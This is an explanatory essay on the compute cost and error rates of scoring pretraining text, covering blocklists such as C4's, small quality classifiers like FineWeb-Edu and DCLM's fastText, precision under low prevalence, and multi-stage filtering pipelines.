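# Scoring trillions of tokens for pretraining: what it costs and how often it errs

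## How a corpus is scored, and how cost and error are counted

Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage of building a language model. The model reads an enormous collection of text, the pretraining corpus, and learns to predict each token from the ones before it. A token is the unit of text a model reads, on average about three quarters of an English word. Most of the corpus usually comes from the web, often through Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Developers add code, books, court opinions, scientific papers and, increasingly, text written by other language models.

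Web text includes spam, abuse, people's private details and occasionally dangerous instructions, and a model learns from all of it. People can't read trillions of words, so developers use programs to score each piece of text for a property such as harmfulness, topic or quality. They use the scores to decide how to handle the text before training. Scoring takes computing power, and some scores are wrong.

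Current corpora run to tens of trillions of tokens. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained the larger of the two models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) on 33 trillion tokens, or roughly 25 trillion words. *K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, documents a fully open corpus of 22 trillion tokens, about 10 trillion of them synthetic. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that language datasets grow by a factor of 3.7 a year, though it lists 36 trillion tokens for Alibaba's Qwen3 in April 2025, more than DeepSeek's 33 trillion. Outsiders can usually learn how big a corpus is but not what is in it. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, checked the documentation of 41 model releases and found that 37 adequately disclosed the size of their data, but only three adequately disclosed its breakdown by subject.

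### The unit, the scorer and the action

Scoring a corpus requires choosing a unit of text to score. The unit is usually a document, such as a web page, a paper or a file of code, but it can be as small as a single token. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, split documents into sentences and scored each sentence for toxicity, because their classifier (a program that scores text for a property) was trained mostly on short online comments. They scored Python code line by line.

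A developer who wants to keep or drop whole documents has to combine the scores of their smaller pieces, and the method affects which documents are dropped. For filtering, Korbak and colleagues averaged the scores across a document. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological weapons from the corpus of a mid-sized model. They cut long documents into chunks and flagged a document if any chunk scored too high. Averaging can miss a long article with one vile paragraph, which the any-chunk rule catches. But under the any-chunk rule, longer harmless documents are more likely to be wrongly flagged. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless chunks, and its mistakes are independent of each other, it wrongly flags nearly 10% of harmless documents that are ten chunks long.

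The unit also matters when reading other people's percentages. The K2 Team sorted 7.75 billion web documents into quality tiers, and the lowest tier holds 13% of the documents but only 6.5% of the tokens, because poor pages tend to be short. Removing that tier could be reported as removing either 13% or 6.5% of the data.

The scorer that needs the least compute is a blocklist, a list of words or phrases whose presence flags a document. Small classifiers need more, and language models, which read the text much as a chatbot would, need the most. Developers can combine several scorers. *K2-Horizon* describes three small quality classifiers whose scores the team mapped onto a common 20-step scale. The highest of the three scores decided each document's tier, so a document needed a high score from only one classifier to reach a high tier.

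The developer picks a threshold, flags text that scores above it, and can change it later without paying to score the corpus again. For example, the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training on 10 trillion tokens of a broad mixture, then filtering the same corpus again at a much higher quality threshold and training on what remained for another trillion tokens.

What happens to the text after that is a separate choice, and Korbak and colleagues define the two main options side by side. In filtering, the developer discards every document that scores on the wrong side of the threshold. Write R for a score where higher means better, t for the threshold, and log π(x) for the log of the probability that the model gives to document x, the quantity that ordinary training pushes up. Filtering then amounts to this:

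contribution of document x = log π(x) if the average R of its sentences is above t, and 0 otherwise

To keep the amount of training the same, Korbak and colleagues went through the surviving documents more than once.

Conditional training keeps all the text in the corpus. The developer inserts a special marker, called a control token, before each sentence or line. The marker is "good" if the score reaches the threshold and "bad" if it doesn't. The model learns to predict both the markers and the text, so it learns what each kind of text looks like and which marker goes with it. When the model is later used, the developer starts its output with the "good" marker. Earlier work had put one marker at the start of each document, but Korbak and colleagues found that marking each segment worked substantially better.

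If a classifier wrongly flags a harmless page, filtering deletes the page, while conditional training keeps it but teaches the model that it is bad. Deleting even pages that look worthless can hurt the model. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) trained models on a small sample of Common Crawl and on five filtered versions of it. Their models with at least 330 million parameters eventually did better when trained on the unfiltered sample than on any filtered version. For a full pool of 240 trillion tokens, they predict that this could happen from about 10^30 FLOPs of training compute. By the cost rule below, DeepSeek's larger model took about 10^25 FLOPs, so the prediction applies to training runs much larger than current ones. The result also concerns general quality filters, which are meant to lower the model's average loss, and a developer who removes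 weapons text has a different goal.

The remaining option is to rewrite the text, which is the most expensive because a language model has to read the old text and write the new. It is feasible at scale. The K2 Team used a language model to turn worked math solutions into dialogues and produced 1.5 trillion tokens, although they did this to add variety, not to repair flagged text.

### What scoring costs

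Computation is usually measured in FLOPs, or floating-point operations, such as single additions or multiplications. When a neural network processes text, each parameter (one of the adjustable numbers that make up the model) is used in about one multiplication and one addition per token. Scoring requires only a forward pass, which is one pass of the text through the model, so scoring D tokens with a model of N parameters takes about 2ND FLOPs.

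Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change. For a single layer, *TESSERA v2* (2026), a paper on models for Earth observation, counts 2 FLOPs per parameter to carry the error signal back through the layer and another 2 to compute the correction to the layer's own parameters. Adding the forward pass gives 6ND. Attention, the part of the network that compares tokens with each other, is counted separately, and its compute grows with the square of the text's length. In a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters on any given token, N is the number of active parameters. *When Does Reasoning Help Entity Disambiguation?* (2026) follows this convention. For DeepSeek's larger model, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, N is the 49 billion that are active.

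Dividing the scoring cost by the training cost gives the share that scoring adds to the bill:

(2 × N_scorer × D_pool) ÷ (6 × N_model × D_train) = (N_scorer × D_pool) ÷ (3 × N_model × D_train)

Here D_pool is the amount of text the scorer reads and D_train the amount the model trains on, counting repeats. If the two are equal, only the sizes of the scorer and the model matter:

| Scorer | Beside a 124-million-parameter model | Beside a 6.9-billion-parameter model | Beside a model with 49 billion active parameters |
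|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million parameters | 33% | 0.6% | 0.08% |
| 400 million parameters | 108% | 1.9% | 0.27% |
| 8 billion parameters | 22 times the training cost | 39% | 5.4% |

The scorer does the same work in every column, and only the size of the model being trained changes. The top-left cell matches a real case. Korbak and colleagues scored text for toxicity with a classifier built on a 124-million-parameter network and trained models of the same size, so by this rule scoring took a third as much compute as a training run. In the right-hand column, where the model is the size of DeepSeek's, the same classifier's share is negligible. A researcher who finds a scoring method too expensive on a small model has therefore learned very little about what it would cost a frontier developer.

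Real training runs often use more compute than 6ND. O'Brien and colleagues measured 8.32ND on theirs, mostly because they saved memory by recomputing parts of the forward pass instead of storing them. At that figure, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.2, and scoring takes even less compute relative to training. (Their appendix puts the backward pass at 2ND, which must be a slip for 4ND, since their total of 6ND is correct.)

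The other ratio, D_pool to D_train, has the opposite effect, because a developer who discards text has to score more than the model will read. Mohri and colleagues report that for DCLM-Baseline, a heavily filtered web dataset, simple rules about language, repetition and the like leave 13% of the raw crawl, and removing duplicates and applying a quality classifier reduces that to 2.1%. The classifier reads up to six tokens for each one it keeps, which multiplies its entry in the table by up to six. If it ran on the raw crawl, the entry would rise nearly fiftyfold, which is a good argument for applying the simple rules first. But a developer only has to score the text once and can train several models on the result, as the K2 Team did with four.

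Yin and Rush (2024), in *Compute-Constrained Data Selection*, compared the compute used to choose training examples with the compute used to train on them, over more than 600 runs. Word statistics take almost no compute, and small embedding models (which turn a text into a list of numbers) take very little. Methods that use a language model's own predictions need one forward pass per example, and methods that use its gradients need the compute of about three. Yin and Rush concluded that the one-pass methods are worth their compute only if the model being trained is about five times the size of the model choosing the data, and the gradient methods only if it is ten times the size. Their experiments concern finetuning, the shorter training that follows pretraining, and they judge a method by benchmark scores. A harm filter has a benefit that those benchmarks do not measure, so it need not meet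 these thresholds to be worthwhile.

The formula also leaves out the compute needed to build the scorer. In O'Brien and colleagues' most thorough setup, filtering came to 0.83% of training FLOPs. About 70% of that was used to produce labels and example texts with larger language models and to train the classifier. This amount stays fixed as the corpus grows.

Developers rent or own graphics processors (GPUs) rather than paying per FLOP, so the natural unit of cost is the GPU-hour, which is one processor occupied for one hour whether or not it is busy. The relative cost of filtering can look very different in GPU-hours and in FLOPs. O'Brien and colleagues report that their filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 of Nvidia's H100 processors, which is 2,880 GPU-hours. Training took about 15,632 GPU-hours. Filtering therefore used 18% as many GPU-hours as training, but running the classifier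 took only about 0.25% as many FLOPs. Each GPU performed 558 trillion operations a second during training. Dividing the classifier's FLOPs by its GPU time gives about 7 trillion a second during filtering.

The gap is surely due in part to keyword matching, which runs on ordinary processors and adds to the running time but not to the FLOP count. A small classifier also processes text so quickly that it may spend much of its time waiting for input. Better engineering could close much of the gap, so the FLOP share is best treated as a lower bound.

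### How to count the errors

A classifier can flag harmless text (a false positive) or miss the text the developer is looking for, called the target (a false negative). Suppose 1,000 out of a million documents belong to the target, a share, or prevalence, of 0.1%. Suppose also that the classifier catches 95% of the target documents and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
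|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,940 | 989,060 | 1,000,000 |

Recall is the share of target text that the classifier flags, which is 950 out of 1,000, or 95%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless text that it flags, which is 9,990 out of 999,000, or 1%. Precision is the share of flagged text that belongs to the target, which is 950 out of 10,940, or 8.7%. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. Accuracy is 99%, which is lower than the 99.9% that a program would score by flagging nothing.

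Nothing is broken in this classifier. There are 999 harmless documents for every target document, and 1% of a very large number is still a lot. Bayes' rule gives the general relation:

precision = (recall × prevalence) ÷ (recall × prevalence + false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence))

With recall and false-positive rate fixed, precision depends only on prevalence. On a test set that is half target text, this classifier has a precision of 99%. At a prevalence of 1%, precision drops to 49%, at 0.1% to 8.7%, and at 0.01% to under 1%. To reach 50% precision at a prevalence of 0.1%, the classifier would have to cut its false-positive rate from 1% to just under 0.1%.

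Precision on a test set is a poor guide to precision on a corpus unless the two have similar prevalence, and they rarely do. O'Brien and colleagues tested their keyword filter on about 30,000 documents, 36% of them on target, and got a precision of 44% and a recall of 98%, which means the filter flagged about 69% of the harmless test documents. On the real corpus it flagged only 8.4% of all documents. Prevalence alone cannot explain that difference. The harmless test documents were largely biology papers and web pages that the keyword filter had already flagged, which made them the hardest cases available, while most of the web looks nothing like virology. The false-positive rate therefore depends on which harmless text the filter is tested on, and using Bayes' rule to apply a test set's rate to a corpus can produce large errors.

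Low precision may matter less for filtering than it seems. The developer in the example removes 95% of the target and loses 1% of the harmless text, a trade many would accept. But false positives cluster near the edges of the target, so a filter for bioweapons text may remove very little text about cooking or sports but a large share of ordinary microbiology. Low precision looks worse for conditional training, since nine tenths of the text marked "bad" would be harmless and the model would not learn clearly what the marker means.

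Recall is harder to estimate than precision. A developer can estimate precision in an afternoon by reading a few hundred flagged documents, but estimating recall on the real corpus requires finding the misses. In the example, 50 of the 989,060 unflagged documents are misses, or about one in 20,000, so a random sample of a thousand would most likely contain none. Published recall figures therefore tend to come from test sets with target text planted in advance, and they hold only for target text that resembles the planted text.

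### Putting a cheap filter first

Since most of a corpus is obviously harmless, it makes sense to let something cheap dismiss most of it and to spend the expensive classifier on the rest. This is a multi-stage pipeline, and its cost per document is

cost of the cheap stage + (share escalated × cost of the expensive stage)

O'Brien and colleagues' keyword filter escalated 8.4% of pretraining documents to their classifier. The share of tokens escalated was probably higher, since longer documents are more likely to contain the two keywords needed for escalation.

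Later stages cannot recover a document that the cheap stage misses, so the stages' recalls multiply. If the keywords catch 98% of the target documents and the classifier then recognizes 95% of those that reach it, the pipeline catches about 93%. Even a perfect classifier would only raise that to 98%. It therefore makes sense to set the cheap stage to flag far too much and let the classifier remove the false positives.

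False-positive rates also multiply, so a pipeline can be much more precise than a single stage. If the keywords wrongly escalate 8% of harmless documents and the classifier wrongly flags 1% of those, the combined false-positive rate is 0.08%. At a prevalence of 0.1%, this raises precision from under 9% to about 54%.

That figure is almost certainly too high. It is right only if the classifier is as accurate on escalated documents as on the web at large, and escalated documents already look like the target. If the classifier wrongly flags 5% of them instead of 1%, precision falls back to 19%. A developer therefore needs to measure the classifier's error rate on the text that actually reaches it, rather than on random web pages.

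## Keyword blocklists: the C4 corpus and its audits

The best-studied blocklist in pretraining is the one used to filter C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus. Google researchers built C4 from Common Crawl's April 2019 snapshot and trained their T5 language model on it. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019) describes the filter, which removed any page containing a word on the public "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene or Otherwise Bad Words". The researchers thought offensive language, placeholder text and source code were all unlikely to help with the tasks they were studying.

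According to *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021), the list was created to keep bad words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions. Wrongly blocking a suggestion loses only a few words, but C4's rule deletes an entire web page, which can run to thousands of words, for a single match.

Dodge and colleagues published C4 both with and without the list applied, so the effect is easy to calculate:

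| | Pages | Tokens | Tokens per page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the list | 395 million | 198 billion | 501 |
| With the list | 365 million | 156 billion | 427 |
| Removed | 30 million | 42 billion | 1,400 |

The list removed 7.6% of the pages but 21% of the tokens. The removed pages were on average more than three times as long as the ones that stayed, at least partly because a longer page has more chances to contain a listed word.

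### Matching thousands of phrases in one pass

The Aho-Corasick algorithm, which Alfred Aho and Margaret Corasick invented in 1975, checks a page against a whole list of phrases in one pass. With a list like the 6,178 biology terms that O'Brien and colleagues used, searching for each phrase separately would take 6,178 passes through every page.

Before reading any text, the program merges all the phrases into a tree of characters, in which phrases with the same beginning share a branch. It then gives each point in the tree a fallback link to follow when the next character of the text doesn't fit. The link leads to the longest ending of the text just read that is also the beginning of a listed phrase.

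Suppose the list contains "nerve agent" and "agent orange", and the text reads "nerve agent orange". The program follows the first branch to its end and records a match. The next character is a space, which doesn't continue that branch, so the program takes the link to "agent" on the other branch and continues from there to find "agent orange" without rereading any letters.

Each character takes the program at most one step deeper into the tree, and each link takes it at least one step back up, so it can't follow more links than the number of characters it has read. A text of n characters therefore takes at most about 2n steps, plus one for each match, however long the list is. A longer list needs a bigger tree and more memory, but a laptop can easily handle a few thousand phrases. The steps are table lookups with almost no arithmetic, so they run well on ordinary processors and there is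 no reason to use a GPU.

*Olmo 3* (2025), which documents an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, reports the cost of this kind of work in unusual detail. The team started with 252.6 billion documents and removed 2.3 billion whose web addresses contained banned words. This step took 1.68% of a processing run that lasted about 1,030 machine-hours and cost $11,300, which comes to about 17 machine-hours and $190.

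Matching a word list against the full text of pages would cost more than matching it against web addresses, which are short. The team's length filters, which process page text, took 8% of the run, or about $900, and a word list would probably cost about the same. Either way, the cost is tiny compared with that of pretraining the smaller, 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, which took roughly 214,000 GPU-hours at the speed the team reports.

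### What the list removed from C4

Dodge and colleagues sampled 100,000 of the pages that the blocklist had removed from C4 and sorted them into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 of the clusters, holding 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Other clusters were about medicine, science, law, politics, religion, gaming and infant care.

The audit shows that the list removed a lot of text its users would have wanted to keep, but it doesn't measure how many false positives there were overall. The 31% figure isn't the list's precision, because the list also targets slurs and insults, and some of the other clusters were hate speech. A cluster's topic also doesn't determine whether a particular page in it is offensive.

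Dodge and colleagues searched for 22 patterns that name identities, such as religions, ethnic groups and sexual orientations, and measured how strongly each was associated with removal. Sexual orientations had the strongest association. The team then read a random sample of 50 removed pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", and judged 22% of the "lesbian" pages and 36% of the "gay" pages to be inoffensive or not sexual. Several were about same-sex marriage or dating. With a sample this small, either figure could easily be off by ten percentage points.

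The differences between dialects were much larger. Dodge and colleagues classified each page by its most likely dialect, using a statistical model that other researchers had trained on 60 million tweets and US census data. The list removed 42% of the pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% in White-aligned English and 7.2% in the remaining category. A model trained on tweets may partly associate swear words with a dialect, which would exaggerate the gap, but this is unlikely to explain all of a nearly sevenfold difference.

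After filtering, African American English made up 0.07% of C4's pages. The blocklist removed two fifths of the pages in that dialect, but working backward from the removal rate, I estimate that their share would have been only about 0.11% without it. Most of the shortage must therefore come from the web itself, C4's other filters or the dialect model's trouble with web pages.

The filtering also affected T5's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Its English vocabulary came from the filtered corpus, so it has no token for "sex" and splits the word into "s" and "ex".

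Dodge and colleagues expected models trained on such data to do worse on text from and about minorities, but did not test this. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, ran the closest experiment. They took C4, with the word list already applied, and filtered it further with Perspective API, a toxicity classifier trained on online comments. They trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on the results. The strictest of their three thresholds kept 22% of the documents.

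Filtering made the models less toxic. Across 25 unprompted samples, the chance that the classifier would score at least one as toxic fell from 16% to 4% under the strictest filter. However, that model predicted C4 text only about as well as an unfiltered model a third of its size. Before filtering, the model predicted sentences about female and male actors equally well, but afterward it did worse on those about women. Among the ethnic groups tested, predictions worsened most for text about Hispanic Americans, which the unfiltered model had predicted best. They also worsened more for tweets in African American English than for tweets in White-aligned English.

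The classifier's own mistakes were part of the problem. Among the strictest model's prompted outputs that the classifier still called toxic, 30.2% contained the word "gay". Human readers judged most of the highest-scoring outputs from the most heavily detoxified models to be harmless. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) found similar harm from other detoxification methods and traced it to spurious correlations in the toxicity datasets. If a word like "gay" appears mostly in abusive training examples, a classifier learns to treat the word as a sign of abuse. Replacing a word list with a trained classifier therefore doesn't automatically remove the bias.

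### Innocent words, and harm without bad words

A blocklist produces false positives because most words have more than one use. *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration* (2021) collects real sentences that contain commonly blocked words. One is about a man who "reportedly called her a 'terrorist' when they first met", and another asks whether gay people lack political power. *Fietje* (2024), which describes a Dutch model, acknowledges that its blocklist includes ambiguous words such as "zak", which is an insult but also means "bag".

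Matching parts of words causes more false alarms. *MoganBert-TR* (2026) found that, in Turkish pages it had initially discarded, most matches for the gambling word "bet" were false alarms from words like "Betondan" ("from concrete"). Matching only whole words avoids this but misses compounds and inflected forms, which are common in languages like Turkish and German.

False negatives arise because text can be harmful without containing any particular word. A page could call immigrants an infestation and urge readers to drive them out of town without using an obscene word, and C4's rule would keep it. Adding "infestation" to the list would also remove pages that give advice on bedbugs.

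Both errors can occur in one list. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025) describes a list of 795 keywords for finding text about cybersecurity. The list missed non-English text because all the keywords were English. It also flagged a lot of unrelated text because of words such as "policy", "secure" and "sandbox", and the team eventually excluded 17 keywords from the count that decides whether a text is flagged.

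A blocklist can be useful for choosing which pages a better classifier should score, so Dodge and colleagues went too far in concluding that nobody should use blocklists to filter web corpora. Had Google used C4's list this way, the classifier would have had to score 42 billion tokens instead of 198 billion, and it could have kept the pages on infant care that the list removed. Pages that the list missed would still have gone straight into the corpus. The approach therefore suits technical subjects better than hate speech, because it is difficult to explain how to culture a virus without virology terms but very easy to write something hateful without using any word on a list.

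*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) shows how to build a keyword list for a first stage. To find text about AI turning against people, the researchers listed terms such as "Superintelligence" and "The Terminator". They labeled 529 documents, 230 of them relevant, and aimed to catch all 230 while flagging less than 10% of the training data. The flagged text included a lot about biology, software and the military.

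Catching all 230 would be weaker evidence of high recall than it seems, because the researchers designed the list around those documents and had found many of the 529 by searching for science fiction terms. A story that described a malevolent machine without the usual vocabulary was therefore unlikely to get into the test set.

### Word lists and URL lists in 2025 and 2026

Several recent open corpora apply their blocklists to web addresses instead of, or before, the text. Olmo 3 does this, as does *FineWeb2* (2025), a multilingual corpus that starts from pages that have passed a URL blocklist for adult content. Filtering by address avoids deleting a medical article because of one word, but it misses sites that nobody has listed and whose addresses don't reveal their content. *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?* (2026), an audit of the Slovak part of FineWeb2, still found several groups of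 adult spam pages.

Gold, Schwirjow and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Device*, used both kinds of list to filter data for ELMOD, a small German model from the Fraunhofer research organization. They first applied UT1, a list of undesirable websites that a university in Toulouse maintains, and then the same public word list as C4, in German and English. They removed a page only if more than 0.5% of its words were on the word list, so a page of 1,400 words could contain seven listed words and be kept. In the one crawl for which they give figures, UT1 removed 1.14% of the pages that reached it, and the word list removed 0.91% of the rest. C4's rule, which removed every page with a listed word, had removed 7.6%. The comparison is rough because the languages and earlier filters differ, but the looser rule is surely a large part of the difference.

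*FLUX* (2026), a company's pipeline for English web text, drops C4's word list altogether. It keeps UT1 and three word lists for web addresses, graded by how ambiguous the words are. A word on the strictest list counts wherever it appears in the address, one on the next list only if it stands alone, and words on the third only if two of them appear together. The paper compares four versions of the pipeline on part of a 2025 crawl. Between the third and the fourth, the developers removed C4's list and added six rules that delete individual lines of boilerplate. The corpus grew from 21.0 to 27.2 billion tokens. (One passage implies that the third version had already dropped the list, but the paper's table of filters shows it still active.)

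Rules that delete lines can't make a corpus bigger, so dropping the list must account for the whole increase. C4's list had therefore been removing about 23% of the text that the final version keeps, close to the 21% it removed from C4 six years earlier. A small model trained on the final version averaged 45.45% on a set of benchmarks, while one trained on the same amount of text from the earlier version averaged 44.68%. That gain could be due to the new rules, or to chance, since the developers trained only one model on each version.

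These figures don't show how much of the removed text deserved removal. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, come closer to a new audit. They took English pages from an August 2024 crawl, identified the people mentioned, and checked which mentions were in sentences containing a word from C4's list. Removing those sentences would delete 4.2% of the mentions of Western women and 2.3% of those of Western men. For people with origins in formerly colonized countries, it would delete 3% of the mentions of women and 1.6% of those of men.

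Part of the gap between women and men comes from pornography, which many developers would want to remove. Among the Western women whose mentions the filters removed, the most common occupation was pornographic actor. But the list's most frequent match was "dick", and because the sentences were selected for naming a person, many of those matches are probably men called Dick. A second list, built to detect hate speech, had "married to" among its five most frequent matches.

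Stranisci and Hardmeier also surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and found that most developers no longer disclose the details of their filters. Google's report on its Gemma models, for example, mentions "heuristics and model-based classifiers" for removing harmful or low-quality text but gives no further details.

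## Small quality classifiers run over whole web corpora

A word list takes little compute because it ignores context. A large language model can use context, but running one over a whole corpus would be very expensive. Developers who filter for quality, meaning how useful a text is for training, use small classifiers as a compromise. They have run these over trillions of tokens, so their work provides the best measurements of what scoring costs.

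In the standard recipe, a large model rates a few hundred thousand sample pages according to written instructions. The developers then train a much smaller model to predict those ratings from the text, which is a kind of distillation, and use it to score every page in the corpus. Because the large model reads only the sample, the compute it needs doesn't grow with the corpus. The recipe also works for properties other than quality, such as safety in Dolma 3, the corpus behind Olmo 3.

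### FineWeb-Edu

In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) used this recipe to pick out the educational pages in FineWeb, Hugging Face's 15-trillion-token English web corpus. They had Llama 3 70B, a 70-billion-parameter model, rate 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. Their prompt made the model add up points criterion by criterion, which worked better than asking for a single rating. It also told the model to think of primary and middle school, so it wouldn't favor highly technical pages such as research abstracts.

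In the small model, an existing embedding model with about 110 million parameters converts each page into a list of numbers, and a linear regression computes the page's score as a weighted sum of them. The team trained only the regression's weights, using 410,000 of the ratings. They kept pages with a rounded score of 3 or more to create FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of 1.3 trillion tokens, or about 9% of FineWeb.

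Scoring all 15 trillion tokens took 6,000 GPU-hours on H100s, or 0.4 GPU-hours per billion tokens. If renting an H100 cost $2.50 an hour, for example, that would be $15,000. Finding out whether a filter helps can cost more than running it. The team spent about 80,000 GPU-hours, 13 times as much as on scoring, training more than 70 small models to compare ways of building their datasets.

The small model needed at most 3.3 × 10^21 FLOPs by the 2ND rule. Running Llama 3 70B over the whole corpus instead would have taken 2.1 × 10^24, over 600 times as much and about a fifth of the compute used to train DeepSeek's larger model. Running it over only the 460,000 sample pages, at perhaps 1,000 tokens each, would have taken about 6 × 10^19 FLOPs, or 2% of the small model's total.

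If the small model read every token, each GPU performed about 150 trillion operations a second, about 20 times the rate of O'Brien and colleagues' filtering run. The true rate was probably lower, because the sample code for Hugging Face's *FineWeb-Edu classifier* cuts off long pages and the embedding model accepts at most 512 tokens. The beginning of a page is usually enough to judge its quality fairly well, but a harm filter that read only the beginning would miss anything dangerous further down.

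Hugging Face also published the classifier's results on 46,867 pages that it hadn't trained on. At the threshold of 3, they come to this:

| | Classifier score 3 or more | Classifier score below 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama rating 3 or more | 2,679 | 1,660 | 4,339 |
| Llama rating below 3 | 834 | 41,694 | 42,528 |
| Total | 3,513 | 43,354 | 46,867 |

The positive class for a quality classifier is text to keep, so a good page that the filter deletes is a false negative, whereas in a harm filter a wrongly deleted page is a false positive.

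The classifier identifies educational pages with 76% precision and 62% recall, which gives an F1 score of 68%. Penedo and colleagues report 82%, probably because they averaged that score with the F1 score for all other pages. The score for other pages is 97% because they are so common and mostly easy to classify, and the average of the two is 83%. The 82% would be much too optimistic as a measure of how well the classifier finds educational pages, since it misses 38% of them.

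Most of the mistakes are near the threshold. Of the 1,660 pages that the classifier missed, it gave 96% a score of 2, just under the threshold. Of the 834 that it wrongly kept, Llama had rated 92% a 2 and none a 0. These mistakes are disagreements with Llama's ratings, which the team treated as correct, so they don't show how often the classifier would disagree with a human teacher.

The classifier wrongly keeps only 2% of the pages below the threshold, and its precision is decent because educational pages make up 9% of the test set. If the target made up 0.1% of the corpus, as dangerous text might, precision would be 3% at the same error rates.

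Despite these errors, the filter helped. Penedo and colleagues trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens. Switching from FineWeb to FineWeb-Edu raised their accuracy from 33% to 37% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and from 46% to 57% on ARC, a set of school science questions. But the filter also shifted the corpus toward education and history and away from business, law, entertainment and travel. The model trained on unfiltered FineWeb was generally better at predicting Reddit posts and tweets in African American English. The classifier wasn't designed to remove these texts, but they don't look much like school lessons.

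### The fastText classifier of DCLM

Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) got good results from a far simpler scorer in *DataComp-LM*. They used fastText, a text classifier that runs on ordinary processors, to build the heavily filtered web dataset DCLM-Baseline.

fastText treats a document as a bag of n-grams, which are short runs of words. In this case they are single words and pairs of neighboring words. During training, the program learns a list of numbers, or vector, for each n-gram. To score a document, it looks up the vectors of all its n-grams, averages them, and applies one set of weights to the average. All of these steps are linear, so the trained classifier is equivalent to a table with a single number s(g) for each n-gram g:

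probability that the document is good = σ(average of s(g) over all n-grams in the document)

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The value s(g) is positive for phrases that are common in good examples and negative for phrases that are common in ordinary web pages.

Scoring text with fastText's default vectors of 100 numbers takes about 200 additions per token, compared with about 220 million operations for FineWeb-Edu's embedding model. The fastText program spends most of its time fetching vectors from memory, so most of a GPU's capacity for arithmetic would go unused. If one processor core can score a million tokens a second, 15 trillion tokens would take about 4,200 core-hours, or less than two days on 100 cores. Li and colleagues report using about 1.2 million H100-hours of compute, but that figure covers only model training.

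The method ignores word order beyond neighboring pairs, so a page debunking a conspiracy theory can be hard to tell apart from one promoting it, because they use many of the same words. This matters little for a rough judgment of quality but could matter a lot for detecting harmful content, such as the weapons-related text that Anthropic has tried to detect with fastText.

Li and colleagues labeled each text by its source instead of using a large model's ratings. Their 200,000 good examples came from OpenHermes 2.5, a synthetic collection of instructions and answers, and from popular answers on a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. The 200,000 bad examples were random web pages that had passed simple rules. The team then kept the 10% of documents that the classifier scored highest.

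They compared this filter with several others by training models with 1.4 billion parameters on the results. The scores are averages over 22 tasks, scaled so that guessing gets 0 and a perfect model gets 100:

| Filter | Average score |
|---|---|
| Simple rules only | 27.5 |
| Rules, then a linear classifier on embeddings | 27.2 |
| Rules, then asking a language model whether the text is useful | 28.6 |
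| Rules, then keeping text that a small language model finds predictable | 29.0 |
| Rules, then fastText | 30.2 |

The language model in the third row had 7 billion parameters in the team's best configuration. It needed about 14 billion operations per token, roughly 70 million times as many as fastText, and models trained on the text it selected did worse than those trained on fastText's selections. The gaps are small, and the team acknowledges that it couldn't properly explore how much results vary between runs. Still, there is no sign that scoring with more compute selects better training text.

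The choice of examples had a larger effect. Using Wikipedia for the good examples lowered a 6.9-billion-parameter model's score from 41.0 to 35.7, while leaving out the word pairs lowered it by only one point. Wikipedia surely has better writing than Reddit, so the result also suggests that a useful quality filter need not agree with people about which writing is better. That mismatch would be a problem in a filter for dangerous text, which has to match human judgment about what is dangerous.

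### Combining classifiers and storing many labels

The quality classifiers used to build FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-Baseline select largely different documents. Su, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Nemotron-CC*, ran both classifiers on one Common Crawl snapshot. Of the 11.4 million documents that at least one classifier rated as high quality, only 10.1% got a high rating from both. FineWeb-Edu's classifier alone chose 35.4%, and DCLM's alone chose 54.4%.

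Su and colleagues at Nvidia write that the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM classifiers each have a recall of around 10%, but the figures they cite are the shares of text that each one rates as high quality, not recall. If every document that either classifier chose were good, FineWeb-Edu's recall would be 46% and DCLM's 65%. True recall depends on what counts as good, and the two classifiers measure different things.

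The team solved this by combining three classifiers. Two copy FineWeb-Edu's design and use the same sample pages, but with ratings from two other large models, partly because of the license on Llama's output. The third is DCLM's fastText classifier. As in the K2 Team's corpus, each document got three scores on a 20-step scale, and the highest score placed it in one of 20 groups.

Taking the highest of the three classifiers' scores raises recall but lowers precision, since any one classifier can let a bad page through. This method selected 25% of the text as high quality, roughly double the 9% to 14% that each classifier selected alone. Models with 8 billion parameters did no worse when trained on this larger selection, averaging 59.4 on a set of benchmarks, compared with 58.0 to 58.4 when trained on a single classifier's selection.

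Su and colleagues also found that conventional rule-based filters, which save compute when run first, had been deleting 18% of the tokens that FineWeb-Edu's classifier rated highly. They stopped applying the rules to high-scoring pages, which raised MMLU accuracy from 54.1% to 57.5% in a test.

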